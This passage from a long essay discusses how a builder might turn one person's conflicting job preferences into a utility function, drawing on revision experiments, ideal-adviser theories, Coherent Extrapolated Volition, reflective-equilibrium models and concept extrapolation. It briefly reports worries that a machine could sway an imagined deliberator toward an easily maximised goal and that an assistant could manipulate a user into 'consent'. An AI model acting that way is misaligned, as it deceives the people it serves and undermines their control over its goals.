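Benjamin and colleagues included placebos, pairs of choices that were already consistent. Students changed these only 1.9% of the time, so they weren't changing their answers just because they were asked to look again. But a placebo doesn't show how people react to being told they have been inconsistent. For real conflicts, students read that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another in the next, a wording Benjamin and his coauthors later regretted. Students rarely admitted to choosing what they thought the experimenters wanted, doing so after 0.6% of their revisions and more often when they had refused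 to revise.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's main precaution was to offer people the opposite rules as well. If people had been adopting whatever the experimenter showed them, they would have adopted these too, but only about 10% did in the laboratory. Benjamin and colleagues reply that this doesn't rule out a subtler pressure, because leaving out the drawbacks can make a simple, logical rule appealing, but not an absurd one. Nielsen and Rehbeck also paid people for their choices and let them adopt each rule before they had broken it, so that the reminder came from their own earlier decision rather than from an expert.

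In the online experiment, people who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the independence axiom as to give up the axiom (36% to 17%). People who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. This could be a sign of deference, or it could mean that people lean on a rule when they find a choice hard, which is a good use for a rule. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the most troubling to make, and that they had switched all of them to follow it.

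The cleanest way to avoid this pressure is to never mention the axioms. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Breig and Feldman in which people made 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them, with no hint that anything was wrong. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with expected utility theory, their average score rose from 0.676 to 0.761, about a quarter of the possible improvement. Some of the wish for consistency therefore remains without prompting.

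A builder could combine these precautions when showing Ana her cycle by including some judgements that don't conflict, giving the best reasons for both keeping and breaking the cycle, and asking again a few weeks later. If she resolves it the same way each time, he has good evidence of a synthesis meta-preference. He can't just trust her answer to the simplest question instead, because Benjamin and colleagues found no question format in which people's first answers predicted what they would settle on.

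### Keeping only the rankings that never reverse

Welfare economists have to judge what makes people better off even when nobody can sit down with each of them. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that leaves conflicts unresolved. They describe a choice by the options available and by the conditions in which the person chooses, such as the wording or the time of day. Some conditions may be unacceptable as evidence. Among the rest,

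x is better than y for her exactly when she never chooses y while x is available.

If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, the criterion doesn't rank them.

The criterion can't produce a cycle as long as Ana has to choose something from every set of options. Suppose it ranked research above teaching, teaching above the corporate post, and the corporate post above research. If Ana had all three offers, whichever she took, one ranked above it would be available, which contradicts the definition.

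Suppose she takes research when all three jobs are offered, and otherwise chooses as she told us. She never takes teaching when research is available, or the corporate post when teaching is available, so the criterion ranks research above teaching and teaching above the corporate post. It leaves research and the corporate post unranked, because she takes research from the three offers but the corporate post when those two are the only offers. The resulting ranking has no cycles, but it isn't transitive. The only complete ranking that fits it puts research first, teaching second and the corporate post last, and the swaps index gives the same ranking for these four choices.

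The criterion is cautious, and each extra condition the builder accepts can only make it more cautious. If Ana's choice between the monastery and teaching depends on the brochure, the criterion leaves them unranked. To get more rankings, the builder has to throw out some conditions. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if there were evidence that the person had misunderstood her options, for example if Ana had turned down a research post because she wrongly thought it was temporary. Her wish not to be influenced by salary isn't evidence of a misunderstanding, since she knows what the corporate post pays.

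When a student in the revision experiments changes their choice between two investments, this criterion leaves the investments unranked if both choices count, but ranks them if only the revised one counts. Benjamin and colleagues favour the revised choice, because people process information better when they can compare two views of the same problem. That is a good reason to favour it for students who said they had made a mistake, but a weaker one for those who said the questions had changed what they wanted.

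### The inner rational agent

In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized a common assumption behind such corrections. They gave the name "preference purification" to removing the effects of error from someone's choices in order to recover her true preferences. They argued that this treats her as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. Psychologists have found no evidence that this inner agent exists, though they have found plenty of evidence for the distortions.

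Their argument uses a cafeteria where people tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. A customer who knows all the facts, pays full attention and never reasons badly may still want the cake more when it is at the front and the fruit more when that is. Logic doesn't determine how much she should want cake, so she makes no mistake by wanting it more on some days than on others. An economist who calls one of her choices an error has to assume that her true preference doesn't depend on the display, and that assumption doesn't follow from good reasoning alone.

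The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can attribute consistent preferences to someone without believing those preferences exist inside her. On his view, purified preferences are an account of what matters most to a person, "which the agent can affirm or dispute". He conceded that this account is hard to defend if nobody can learn about these preferences from what people do. Benjamin and colleagues offer their procedure as one way to learn about them.

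The study's best evidence that students were doing more than tidying up their answers is that their choices matched better across the two sessions after they reconsidered. Their first answers in each session matched 68.1% of the time and their final answers 72.2%, against about 49% for random choices. Tidying up alone could have made the final answers consistent within each session without making them match better between sessions. But the gain is small compared with the fall in conflicts within a session, and more than a fifth of the final choices differed even among students who saw the same sums of money both times. We'd expect this pattern if the students were partly discovering their preferences and partly making them up.

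A person can also call her earlier choice a mistake without having an inner rational agent. She only needs to hold a standard today that the choice fails to meet, as Savage did. Infante and his coauthors have shown that good reasoning doesn't require her to hold that standard, but many people in the experiments adopted it anyway.

Armstrong's method avoids the central objection because it constructs a utility function instead of trying to describe an inner agent that doesn't exist. The objection still affects the method, though, because the preferences and meta-preferences it builds from may depend on context as much as choices do. If the weight of Ana's interest in the monastery changes after each brochure, averaging the weights is the builder's decision, and he can't defend the average as what she wanted all along.

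He also loses the usual justification for making her consistent. If a consistent agent lay beneath her conflicting preferences, removing the cycle would restore something of hers. Without one, the reason has to be Ana's own wish, if she has it, for her preferences to fit together, or a practical need, such as when a machine must accept one of the offers while she can't be reached. That need justifies picking a post for her but not deleting the judgements that lost. The builder should keep those judgements in case she sees nothing wrong with her cycle.

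## Extrapolating by imagined reflection instead

A builder who doesn't want to settle Ana's cycle with a formula could ask what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them for as long as she needed, then take the answer as her utility function. Ana has to accept a post long before she could finish thinking, so the builder, or a machine working for him, would have to predict what she would conclude.

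### The ideal adviser

Philosophers have used this idea to explain what it means for something to be good for a person. Rosati (1995) calls such accounts "Ideal Advisor" views and traces them to Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton.

In Railton's 1986 version, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he viewed his present situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him even though he has no desire for them.

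Only the adviser's wishes for the actual Ana count, not her wishes for herself. A fully informed Ana would already know everything she could learn in a research post, so she might find the work dull. She could still want the actual Ana, who doesn't know these things, to take it.

Loeb (1995) attributes the appeal of these theories to the intuitions that a person's good must have some connection with what moves her, and that her motives are better guides when she understands the facts. Armstrong accepts much of this, and his procedure removes or qualifies preferences that rest on factual mistakes, such as a wish to protect trees because they can think. The two approaches differ in how far they go beyond correcting such mistakes.

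### Extrapolating one person's volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed idealised wishes as the goal of a powerful AI system. The full proposal combines the wishes of all humanity, but the first step concerns one person. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B. A helper who knows where the diamond is has to imagine a Fred who also knows, and this step is so small that we hardly notice it.

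Other steps are larger. Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The AI system examines Fred's mind and finds that his only motive is hatred and that he made up the danger. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The system predicts that this hope will grow stronger over the years, and that Fred would be horrified by his plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

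He describes the uncertainty in such predictions with three quantities:

- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. If Ana would choose the monastery after some kinds of reflection and a teaching post after others, her volition has a lot of spread.
- Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself, as when someone will complain whether or not he gets a banana. Ana's cycle is a muddle, unless further thought would remove it.
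- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky trusts our distant future selves more to forbid things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. When spread and muddle become too great, a young AI system should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

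This caution makes the method safer, but it may also keep the method from producing a complete utility function for Ana. The method might rule out the corporate post, because nearly every version of her would regret it, and still leave the monastery unranked. Yudkowsky also thinks that people helping one another should extrapolate each other's wishes only a short distance, because they extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his answer.

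### Defining the function by a long deliberation

Yudkowsky described the method of extrapolation only as "something complicated". Christiano (2012) tried to specify a method precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to find a goal rather than the goal itself.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the construction in two steps. We make a mathematical model of one person's brain, and we specify an environment in which the modelled person can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The utility function U is whatever function she produces at the end. *Indirect decision theory* applies a similar definition to a single world w:

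U(w) = how good the person would judge w to be after ideal reflection.

The definition is exact even if nobody runs the deliberation. In the same way, "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)" picks out one number, although nobody can count them. The hope is that a capable AI system could estimate U without running the whole deliberation, as mathematicians estimate the number of primes without counting them.

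Christiano claimed only that this was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences. He didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. A machine able to gain power might not be able to reason about such an abstract definition. The definition also depends on the decisions of a person in a situation very unlike any real person's, so what Ana decides after three centuries alone with a computer may be a poor guide to what she wants next year.

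A critic of the proposal also worried that the machine might influence which utility function the imagined person writes. The machine gets a higher score if U is easy to maximise, so it would benefit if she wrote an easy function. It can't speak to her, but she might try to predict its behaviour while she deliberates, and that behaviour could then affect what she writes. The problem is avoided if she never considers what the machine would do, but it may be hard to keep her from considering it during three centuries of deliberation.

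### Too many lives for one mind

David Sobel argued in 1994 that the fully informed adviser may be impossible. To compare a life in a monastery with a life in research, Ana's adviser needs to know what it is like to live each one. If she lives them one after the other, the first changes how she experiences the second. Part of what a lifelong nun experiences may depend on never having known anything else, and someone who remembers thirty years in a laboratory can't have that experience.

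The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But nobody knows how she would react to remembering hundreds of lives at once, or why we should trust her judgement afterwards. If she instead judges each life while living it, she has many verdicts and no way to combine them. Sobel also worried that an adviser used to near-perfection might conclude that the actual Ana, with her limited life, would be better off dead.

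Rosati objects that what a life is like depends on the character of the person living it, and some character traits are incompatible. A trusting Ana and a suspicious Ana would experience the same office differently, and one adviser can't be both. If the adviser instead keeps a character of her own after taking in all this information, she may be so unlike Ana that Ana has no reason to care what she thinks.

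*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) applies Sobel's objections to the single-person version of Yudkowsky's proposal and suggests replacing the adviser with a parliament. Its members would be versions of Ana extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. They would vote and trade with one another, and none would have to hold every life in her mind.

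Yudkowsky replied to Sobel in a comment on the post. He thought a system could compare Ana's possible lives using abstract models of them, without living or forgetting any. He also didn't think that knowing what a life feels like always gives someone a reason to choose it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think it was a great idea, but he didn't want a machine to treat that future craving as a reason to give him the drug. He thought the system should judge his possible life as an addict by his current values.

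He traced the adviser's grim verdict to a known inconsistency. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand, and losses weigh roughly twice as much as equal gains. An adviser who had known perfection and judged this way would see Ana's life as an enormous loss. Any procedure that makes Ana's preferences consistent has to convert gains and losses into values for outcomes anyway, and ordinary improvements in her life would then count as gains. Another commenter answered more simply that such an adviser should recommend improving Ana's life, not ending it.

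These replies work better for a machine than for a philosophical theory. Sobel was attacking accounts of what a person's good *is*, and an approximation may be useful even when no perfect adviser could exist. But the replies give up much of the appeal of imagined reflection. If the lives are judged by Ana's present values, the builder can no longer learn from reflection which of those values should take priority, which is what he wanted to know. The parliament has the same problem, since somebody must choose its members and its voting rules. One commenter asked why people who don't accept a parliament as the final answer to conflicts between persons should accept it for conflicts within one person.

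*Against utilitarianism*, which discusses Sobel's attack, suggests doing without the adviser. If information changes people's desires, we can look for the causes, such as fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy. Once we understand these well enough, we could ask directly how much of each a life contains. This is simpler than imagining a strange mind, but a theory of why people value these things doesn't determine how much of one is worth how much of another to Ana.

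### Which reflection?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a broader objection in 2021, although he had regarded some version of this approach as his best guess about what makes things valuable. He argued that many procedures could be considered the ideal one, that they may give different answers, and that no fact about the world determines which one is right.

Carlsmith separates two jobs that idealisation is supposed to do. The first is to correct mistakes about how to get what we already want, as when someone is kind to a puppy that is secretly an unfeeling robot. The second is to decide which attitude should give way when attitudes conflict, and most of his examples, like Ana's cycle, require this too. A paperclip-making machine whose goal is written in a known part of its code can become smarter without any doubt about whether its goal has changed. People have no such part, so we can't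 hold their values fixed while we improve everything else.

Carlsmith shows how far this could go by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favourite world is full of intricate mirrored machines that compute something he can't understand. It warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether this being sees something precious that he is missing or has become an alien that merely started out as him.

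More ordinary influences raise the same question. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist could say that the book brainwashes people or that it shows them a better way to live, and after reading it he would choose the second description. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* allows someone to consider more arguments as long as the arguments aren't "hacking my brain". That condition is sensible, but we can't apply it without knowing which changes of mind count as hacking.

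Carlsmith considers three places to look for a standard.

He first tries to find a procedure that is best whatever the person thinks of it, and full information is the strongest candidate. But the order in which someone learns things may change which preferences she ends up with. Full information can also leave the conflict unresolved. Ana could know every fact about the three posts and still have to decide how much interest matters compared with pay.

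He then turns to the procedure that the person herself favours. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* gives a similar answer, accepting changes of value that satisfy her own higher-order criteria. But Ana may be as torn about procedures as about jobs. She may trust calm reflection on Monday and strong feeling on Friday. And if her opinion about procedures can't be corrected, she can't reject a method on the ground that it would make her give up something she cherishes.

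Finally, he asks which procedure an idealised version of Ana would favour, but we need a procedure to find that version in the first place. Requiring the idealised Ana to approve of the process that produced her doesn't help, because a skilful brainwasher could make his victim grateful for the treatment. Adding more checks doesn't settle it either, because if ten copies of Ana spend a thousand years examining each step, we can still ask why there aren't a hundred copies, or another group to check the first.

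The best reply is that the procedures may converge. Perhaps almost every reasonable version of Ana puts research first, whatever order she read her books in. Even if the versions don't fully converge, they may agree on a lot. Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can be confident that devoting his life to eating bricks would be a mistake.

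A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that betting on convergence is safe only for someone whose values are still open. She loses nothing if the procedures diverge, since no answer is then better than any other. A person with firm convictions could lose something she thinks worth fighting for, in exchange for the result of a somewhat arbitrary process. Ana could reasonably defer to imagined reflection about the monastery, on which she has no view, and refuse to defer about cruelty.

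Carlsmith concludes that we should treat idealised selves as advisers and decide how far to trust each one. He compares this to existentialism, because the decision partly creates the values it expresses. This is good advice for Ana, but it leaves her builder with a problem. If he chooses which imagined Ana to trust while she can't be reached, he is partly creating her values for her.

### A formal model of reflection

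Many philosophers describe good reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her particular judgements to each other until they fit. In 2021 Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned this into a computer model. The modeller supplies a list of sentences, the logical relations between them and the person's initial commitments, which are the sentences she first accepts or rejects. A theory is a set of principles drawn from the same list. The model measures three things.

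- Account is how well the theory fits her current commitments. Contradicting a commitment or failing to cover it costs 1 point, and implying something on which she has no view costs 0.3.
- Systematicity is how much follows from how few principles.
- Faithfulness is how many of her initial commitments survive. Adding new ones costs nothing.

Each measure equals 1 minus the square of the relevant shortfall, so small failures matter little and large ones matter a lot. In the standard setting, the total score is

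0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

The program first chooses the theory that scores best with her initial commitments. It then keeps that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that score best with it. It alternates between these two steps until neither changes anything.

We can run the model by hand for Ana. The list has six sentences: her three comparisons and three principles, which are that the more interesting post is better, that the more secure one is, and that the better-paid one is. Each principle ranks the posts as before, with research first for interest, teaching first for security and the corporate post first for pay, so each agrees with two of her comparisons and contradicts the third.

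Each principle also implies three things she hasn't said, namely that it is true and the other two are false. The penalty is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 out of a possible 6, so account is 1 − (1.9/6)² = 0.90. A theory with one principle has a systematicity of 1, so the three principles tie and the program picks one at random. If it picks interest, Ana gives up her preference for the corporate post over research. If it picks security, she gives up the one for research over teaching, and if it picks pay, the one for teaching over the corporate post. All three results are stable and have the same score.

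Ana's wish about salary helps if we enter it as a fourth commitment, one that rejects the pay principle. The pay principle then has a penalty of 2.6, so the corporate post can no longer come first, but interest and security still tie at 1.6. Armstrong's procedure put research clearly ahead because it used the strengths of her preferences (4, 2 and 3), whereas in this model a commitment is either held or not.

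Now suppose nobody had asked Ana about salary or asked her to compare the corporate post with research. Her two remaining comparisons fit the interest principle, so the program adopts it and concludes that research beats the corporate post, the reverse of what she would have said if asked. Leaving out a different comparison would have put a different post first.

The starting point also matters in larger simulations. Andreas Freivogel used the model in 2023 to test whether people with different initial commitments would converge. They often reached different equilibria, but the process increased agreement between them. This supports the moderate reply to Carlsmith, that reflection rules out some answers without leaving only one. The evidence comes from short lists of abstract sentences, so it can't show how much real people would converge.

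### Reflecting with a language model

Builders can now help a real person do some reflection instead of simulating centuries of it. In 2025 Carter Blair, Kate Larson and Edith Law had a language model talk with people to help them criticise examples of a machine's behaviour and work out what they thought of it. A second language model used each person's conversation to judge new examples on their behalf. With 30 participants, its judgements were 9–12% more accurate than those of a similar system without the reflective conversation.

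The study is small, its task is narrow, and it measures accuracy by agreement with the participant, so it can't show whether reflection improved anyone's values. The participants were partly constructing their preferences as they talked, and different questions might have led them to construct others. Still, the person is present and can object. A builder could hold several such conversations with Ana, led by models with different instructions, and compare the results. If she drops the salary judgement after all of them, he has a partial measure of what Yudkowsky calls spread, for an extrapolation short enough that she can check it.

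### Why Armstrong's function is not a reflective equilibrium

Armstrong says his synthesised function isn't a reflective equilibrium. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said this was because equilibrium is too easy to reach. Someone indifferent to everything would have no conflicts, and someone with one simple goal would have very few. A process that rewards consistency can therefore reach equilibrium by discarding preferences, and he thinks losing something valuable is a much greater risk than ending up with an untidy result. The formal model's faithfulness measure guards against this, but in the standard setting it has less than a fifth of the weight of systematicity.

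He also distrusts repeated idealisation. He imagines a series of versions of himself, each of whom wants to be more compassionate and becomes so. Eventually one of them values insects as much as humans. A later one values rocks as much as humans and removes the humans because they damage mountains. Each version approves of the next, although the first would have been appalled by the last.

Armstrong's remedy is to tie every stage to the starting point. Suppose each version shifts its concern towards rocks by 5 points and accepts any successor within 5 points of itself. After twenty steps, the total shift is 100 points. If the original person must also approve each version, and accepts at most 10 points of change, the process stops after two steps. Armstrong would take this limit from the person's present preferences, because his own possible future selves include both saints and Nazis, and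 he needs some standard for choosing between them.

Armstrong even counts convergence against reflective equilibrium. He argues that if people with very different preferences all end up with the same ones, the process has discarded most of what made them different. This is a fault only if values have no independent standard of correctness. When pupils with different wrong answers to a sum all reach the right one, the differences they lose are only errors. Armstrong and Carlsmith both doubt that values have such a standard, but someone who believes they do should find convergence encouraging.

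When Ana's judgements conflict, Armstrong's procedure puts her present weights and meta-preferences into a formula that the builder chose. Extrapolation lets an imagined Ana resolve the conflict in her own way, which seems more respectful, but the builder still chooses which imagined Ana to ask. The builder's influence is easier to see in the formula, because Ana can object to a rule that subtracts 2 from 3 but can hardly inspect three hundred years of her own predicted thoughts.

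Suppose Fred hates Steve, and his desire to kill him has a weight of 6 while his wish not to act from hatred has a weight of 4. Armstrong's procedure leaves the desire with a weight of 2, and only Fred's other preferences, such as a fear of prison or a dislike of blood, could outweigh it. Extrapolation removes the desire entirely because Fred would reject it on reflection, but this depends on him already having the wish not to act from hatred. Armstrong accepts that a cruel or selfish person will have a cruel or selfish utility function, and Carlsmith accepts that some perfectly coherent agents would maximise suffering. A builder who wants to protect Steve regardless of Fred's preferences therefore needs a rule that doesn't come from Fred.

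The computations also differ. To build Armstrong's function, the builder must predict Ana's short reactions to millions of one-step hypotheticals and find a way to combine them. The builder can check a sample of these predictions by asking her. Extrapolation requires predicting long chains of thought, in which an early error can change everything that follows, and the result can't be compared with a real Ana who has finished reflecting. If the machine predicts by simulating her in detail, it may also create people who can suffer, perhaps in great numbers. Yudkowsky wants the models to be abstract for this reason, but he admits that he doesn't know how to predict conscious experiences without the model having any.

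Critics of Armstrong's approach think it freezes opinions that people hold only because they haven't finished thinking. One of them, the reader who valued positive conscious experiences, thought people work out what such experiences are by doing philosophy. A machine would then need to learn how to do philosophy too, because a collection of first reactions won't contain the answer. Armstrong concedes part of this. He says people want to keep learning morally, and that his method doesn't capture everything that they, or he, mean by this.

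He does leave some room for reflection. A philosopher with a strong wish for coherent principles will get a more idealised function than most people, because that wish is one of her meta-preferences. The builder could also average Ana's present preferences with those she can reasonably expect to have later, judging what is reasonable by her present standards. If Ana says she wants to think about the monastery for a month before anyone gives it a number, her builder can predict her conclusion and use it, giving it less weight the more his predictions vary. He shouldn't use a prediction about a thousandth year of reflection, which she never asked for and couldn't recognise as hers.

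## Using the function in new situations and at later times

A utility function works in a new situation only if the concepts in it still apply there. Ana's function assigns numbers to research, teaching and corporate posts. In ten years, a research post might consist of supervising software that runs the experiments, and the function doesn't cover that job. Her preferences may also have changed by then, perhaps because of the machine that was acting on her old ones.

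### Purple cubes and strange objects

Armstrong's sorting robot gets 10.46 for a red cube in the right bin and 8.60 for a blue egg. Suppose purple cubes and purple eggs start to arrive. A purple cube is more like a red cube than like a blue egg, but it is neither. The robot's utility function could extend to the purple objects in three ways.

| How the robot treats purple objects | Purple cube in the cube bin | Purple egg in the egg bin |
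|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0 | 0 |
| Counts them in full | 10.46 | 8.60 |
| Counts them in part (say half) | 5.23 | 4.30 |

All three versions agree about every object the robot has sorted before, so its past preferences give no reason to choose one over another. But the versions lead to different behaviour. If a purple cube and a blue egg are about to leave the room and the robot has time to save only one, it will save the cube if purple objects count in full and the egg otherwise. Armstrong says the choice could come from the way the learning program extends concepts, from a default set by the builder or from the robot's meta-preferences. The robot wants its treatment of cubes and eggs to match and wants only the bins to matter, but these meta-preferences don't settle the choice because all three versions satisfy both.

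Then a purple icosahedron arrives, a solid with twenty flat faces. Its colour is halfway between red and blue, and it is nearly as round as an egg but has sharp edges like a cube. Armstrong would classify it by the robot's associations. Colour is the strongest association, but it doesn't help here. If the next strongest is sharp edges, perhaps because the robot has sensitive fingers, the object counts as a cube. A robot with different associations might classify it as an egg.

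A person's associations with a word can also settle borderline cases. Someone who wants "natural" food might accept a healthy lab-grown cheese if she associates the word mainly with health, but refuse it if she associates the word mainly with tradition. The answer then comes from her own concept, but it may reflect an accident of how she learned the word.

Some objects are too strange for this method. Armstrong imagines things on the conveyor belt that change shape, float or give off light, and a button that stops any more from arriving. If the robot's function rewards only correct sorting, the button is worth nothing, because the robot can ignore these objects. But suppose the robot also loses 4.44 for each red cube that leaves the room unsorted and 2 for each blue egg. If one of the objects might count as a cube glued to an egg, the robot could lose 6.44 by letting it leave. Putting it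 in a bin would lose 8.60 or 10.46, depending on the bin, because either bin would be wrong for half of it. A robot that gives possible losses more weight than possible gains might therefore value the button at up to 6.44 for that object alone.

If a machine treated every unfamiliar kind of work as a possible loss, this caution would keep Ana away from jobs she might have loved.

### Translating a function into a new model of the world

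An agent may also replace its whole model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of a machine that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, with its goal defined in terms of the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer clear what its goal refers to.

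He proposes a way to translate the goal and tests it on a small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It gets a utility of 1 for standing at the right end and 0 anywhere else. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

1. Match each new square with an old square or a mixture of old squares, and each old square with a mixture of new ones.
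2. Choose a new square and a step, and use the new model to predict where the agent will end up.
3. Make the same prediction through the old model, by translating the square into old squares, taking the step there and translating the result back.
4. Measure how far the two predictions differ. Do the same for every square and step, in both directions, and for what the agent would see.
5. Adjust the matches until the total difference is as small as possible.
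6. Give each new square the average utility of the old squares it matches.

In symbols, if φ(t | s) is the share of old square t in the match for new square s,

new utility of s = the sum, over all old squares t, of φ(t | s) × old utility of t.

The second column below shows the best result from ten random starting points. The last column shows the same matches applied to a different goal, in which each step to the right is worth 1.

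| New square | Matching old square | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each step right is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The original goal carries over exactly because the agent can see the ends of the corridor, so they match with certainty. The middle is less reliable: a step right from the third square leads to the fourth, but predicting through the old model gives only a 36% chance of landing there. The other goal comes out uneven, with steps worth 1, ½, ½ and 1. An agent that cared about distance would probably want every step to be worth ¾, but that requires a further preference for smoothness, which the method doesn't supply.

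De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models. It also matches situations only by how they behave, which may not be what a person cares about. Suppose a future research post behaves 70% like today's research post and 30% like today's corporate one. If Ana's utilities are 6 for today's research post and 0 for the corporate one, the method gives the future post 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2. But if she liked research because she did the experiments herself, and software does them in the future post, 4.2 is far too high.

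### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong's later work concentrates on this problem. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, points out that people used to define death as the heart stopping. The definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police machine using the old definition would arrest these surgeons for causing deaths. The primer calls this breakdown "model splintering" and uses "concept extrapolation" to mean extending the concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

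Some concepts have one obvious successor, while others have several. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong said that energy had a clear continuation when relativity replaced Newtonian physics. But the old idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel.

He wants a machine to generate several candidates for what its goal might mean, and he thinks generating the right one is harder than choosing it from the candidates. In one of his test problems, a program learns from pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. It then sees smiling people with "sad" written on them. Its goal could have been about the faces or the words, so it should produce both candidates. New examples help because they show which features don't always occur together.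 If the words and faces still always matched, the program would not need to distinguish between them.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the idea to a platform game in which the player gets a reward for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of each level. The researchers then placed it at random in 50,000 new levels.

| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
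|---|---|
| Simple rule: keep moving or jumping right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained program | 59.13% |
| ACE program that pursued both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE program after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

The standard program had learned to go right and mostly picked up coins by accident. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. The ACE program (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) explored 50 of the new levels without receiving reward and produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between two pictures showing what success would look like under each goal. After that, the program trained on its own estimate of the chosen reward.

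These results show that a program can find the intended goal among its candidates without new rewards. But half of ACE's improvement over the standard program came from the person's choice, and ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the results harder for others to check.

Other researchers use similar methods. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a program that learns several ways to classify the same training data, with a penalty when they agree on new data. In some of its tests, a misleading feature predicts every training label. However, *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* finds that such methods are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (September 2025), Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues return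 to the case where a misleading feature predicts every training label. They describe the correct answer in that case as fundamentally underspecified, and propose learning a set of concepts instead of one.

Researchers can score these programs because they know in advance which answer they want, but no such answer exists for a job Ana has never considered. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong described asking a human as a stopgap for current systems. He suggested that a machine could instead combine the candidates cautiously, for example by adding their logarithms.

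Suppose "interesting work" could mean either solving problems oneself or being close to important discoveries. One job scores 9 on the first meaning and 1 on the second, and another scores 5 and 4. Adding the scores puts the first job ahead by 10 to 9. Adding their natural logarithms instead puts the second job ahead by 3.0 to 2.2, because a very low score on either meaning then reduces the total sharply.

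Armstrong described this rule as a placeholder, and it fails when one candidate is the reverse of another. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined someone whose wish for a high bank balance would become a wish for a low one once Bitcoin's blockchain, the growing record of its transactions, reached a certain length. A preference that reverses at that point and one that never does both fit everything the person has done so far. Armstrong replied that a real reversal would probably have left some trace in her behaviour, that her other preferences don't reverse for no reason, and that she would reject the idea if asked. His reply is convincing, but it relies on normative assumptions about which evidence counts.

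A concept can also split into two meanings after the builder has finished. *The Specification Trap* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that must get a user's consent before any important action. Consent might mean explicit approval or approval obtained without manipulation. An assistant that learned the word before this distinction mattered could manipulate Ana into approving something and count that as consent.

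### Averaging over time

Ana's preferences also vary from day to day, so the builder has to decide how long to observe her. Suppose her preference for the corporate post over research usually has a strength of 3, but jumps to 10 on the day she gets a large bill. If the builder measures it only on that day, he or she will mistake a passing worry for a settled preference. Averaged over a week, the strength is (6 × 3 + 10)/7 = 4, and over a month it is about 3.2.

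Averaging over a much longer period creates a different error. Suppose the usual strength has risen by 0.8 a year as her expenses have grown, and has only now reached 3. Ignoring the bill, the average over the last five years is 1, which is how she felt two and a half years ago. Over about 80 days, the bill raises the average by 0.09 and the gradual rise lowers it by about the same amount, so neither matters much.

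No single averaging period suits every preference. A craving that returns each evening remains in an average over any period, and only a meta-preference can reduce it. If Ana sincerely changes her mind, an average discounts the change, as it does the effect of the bill, until enough weeks have passed. The builder could shorten the period for that preference if she says the change is permanent, although people feeling a strong urge often say so too.

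### Weighing past and future selves

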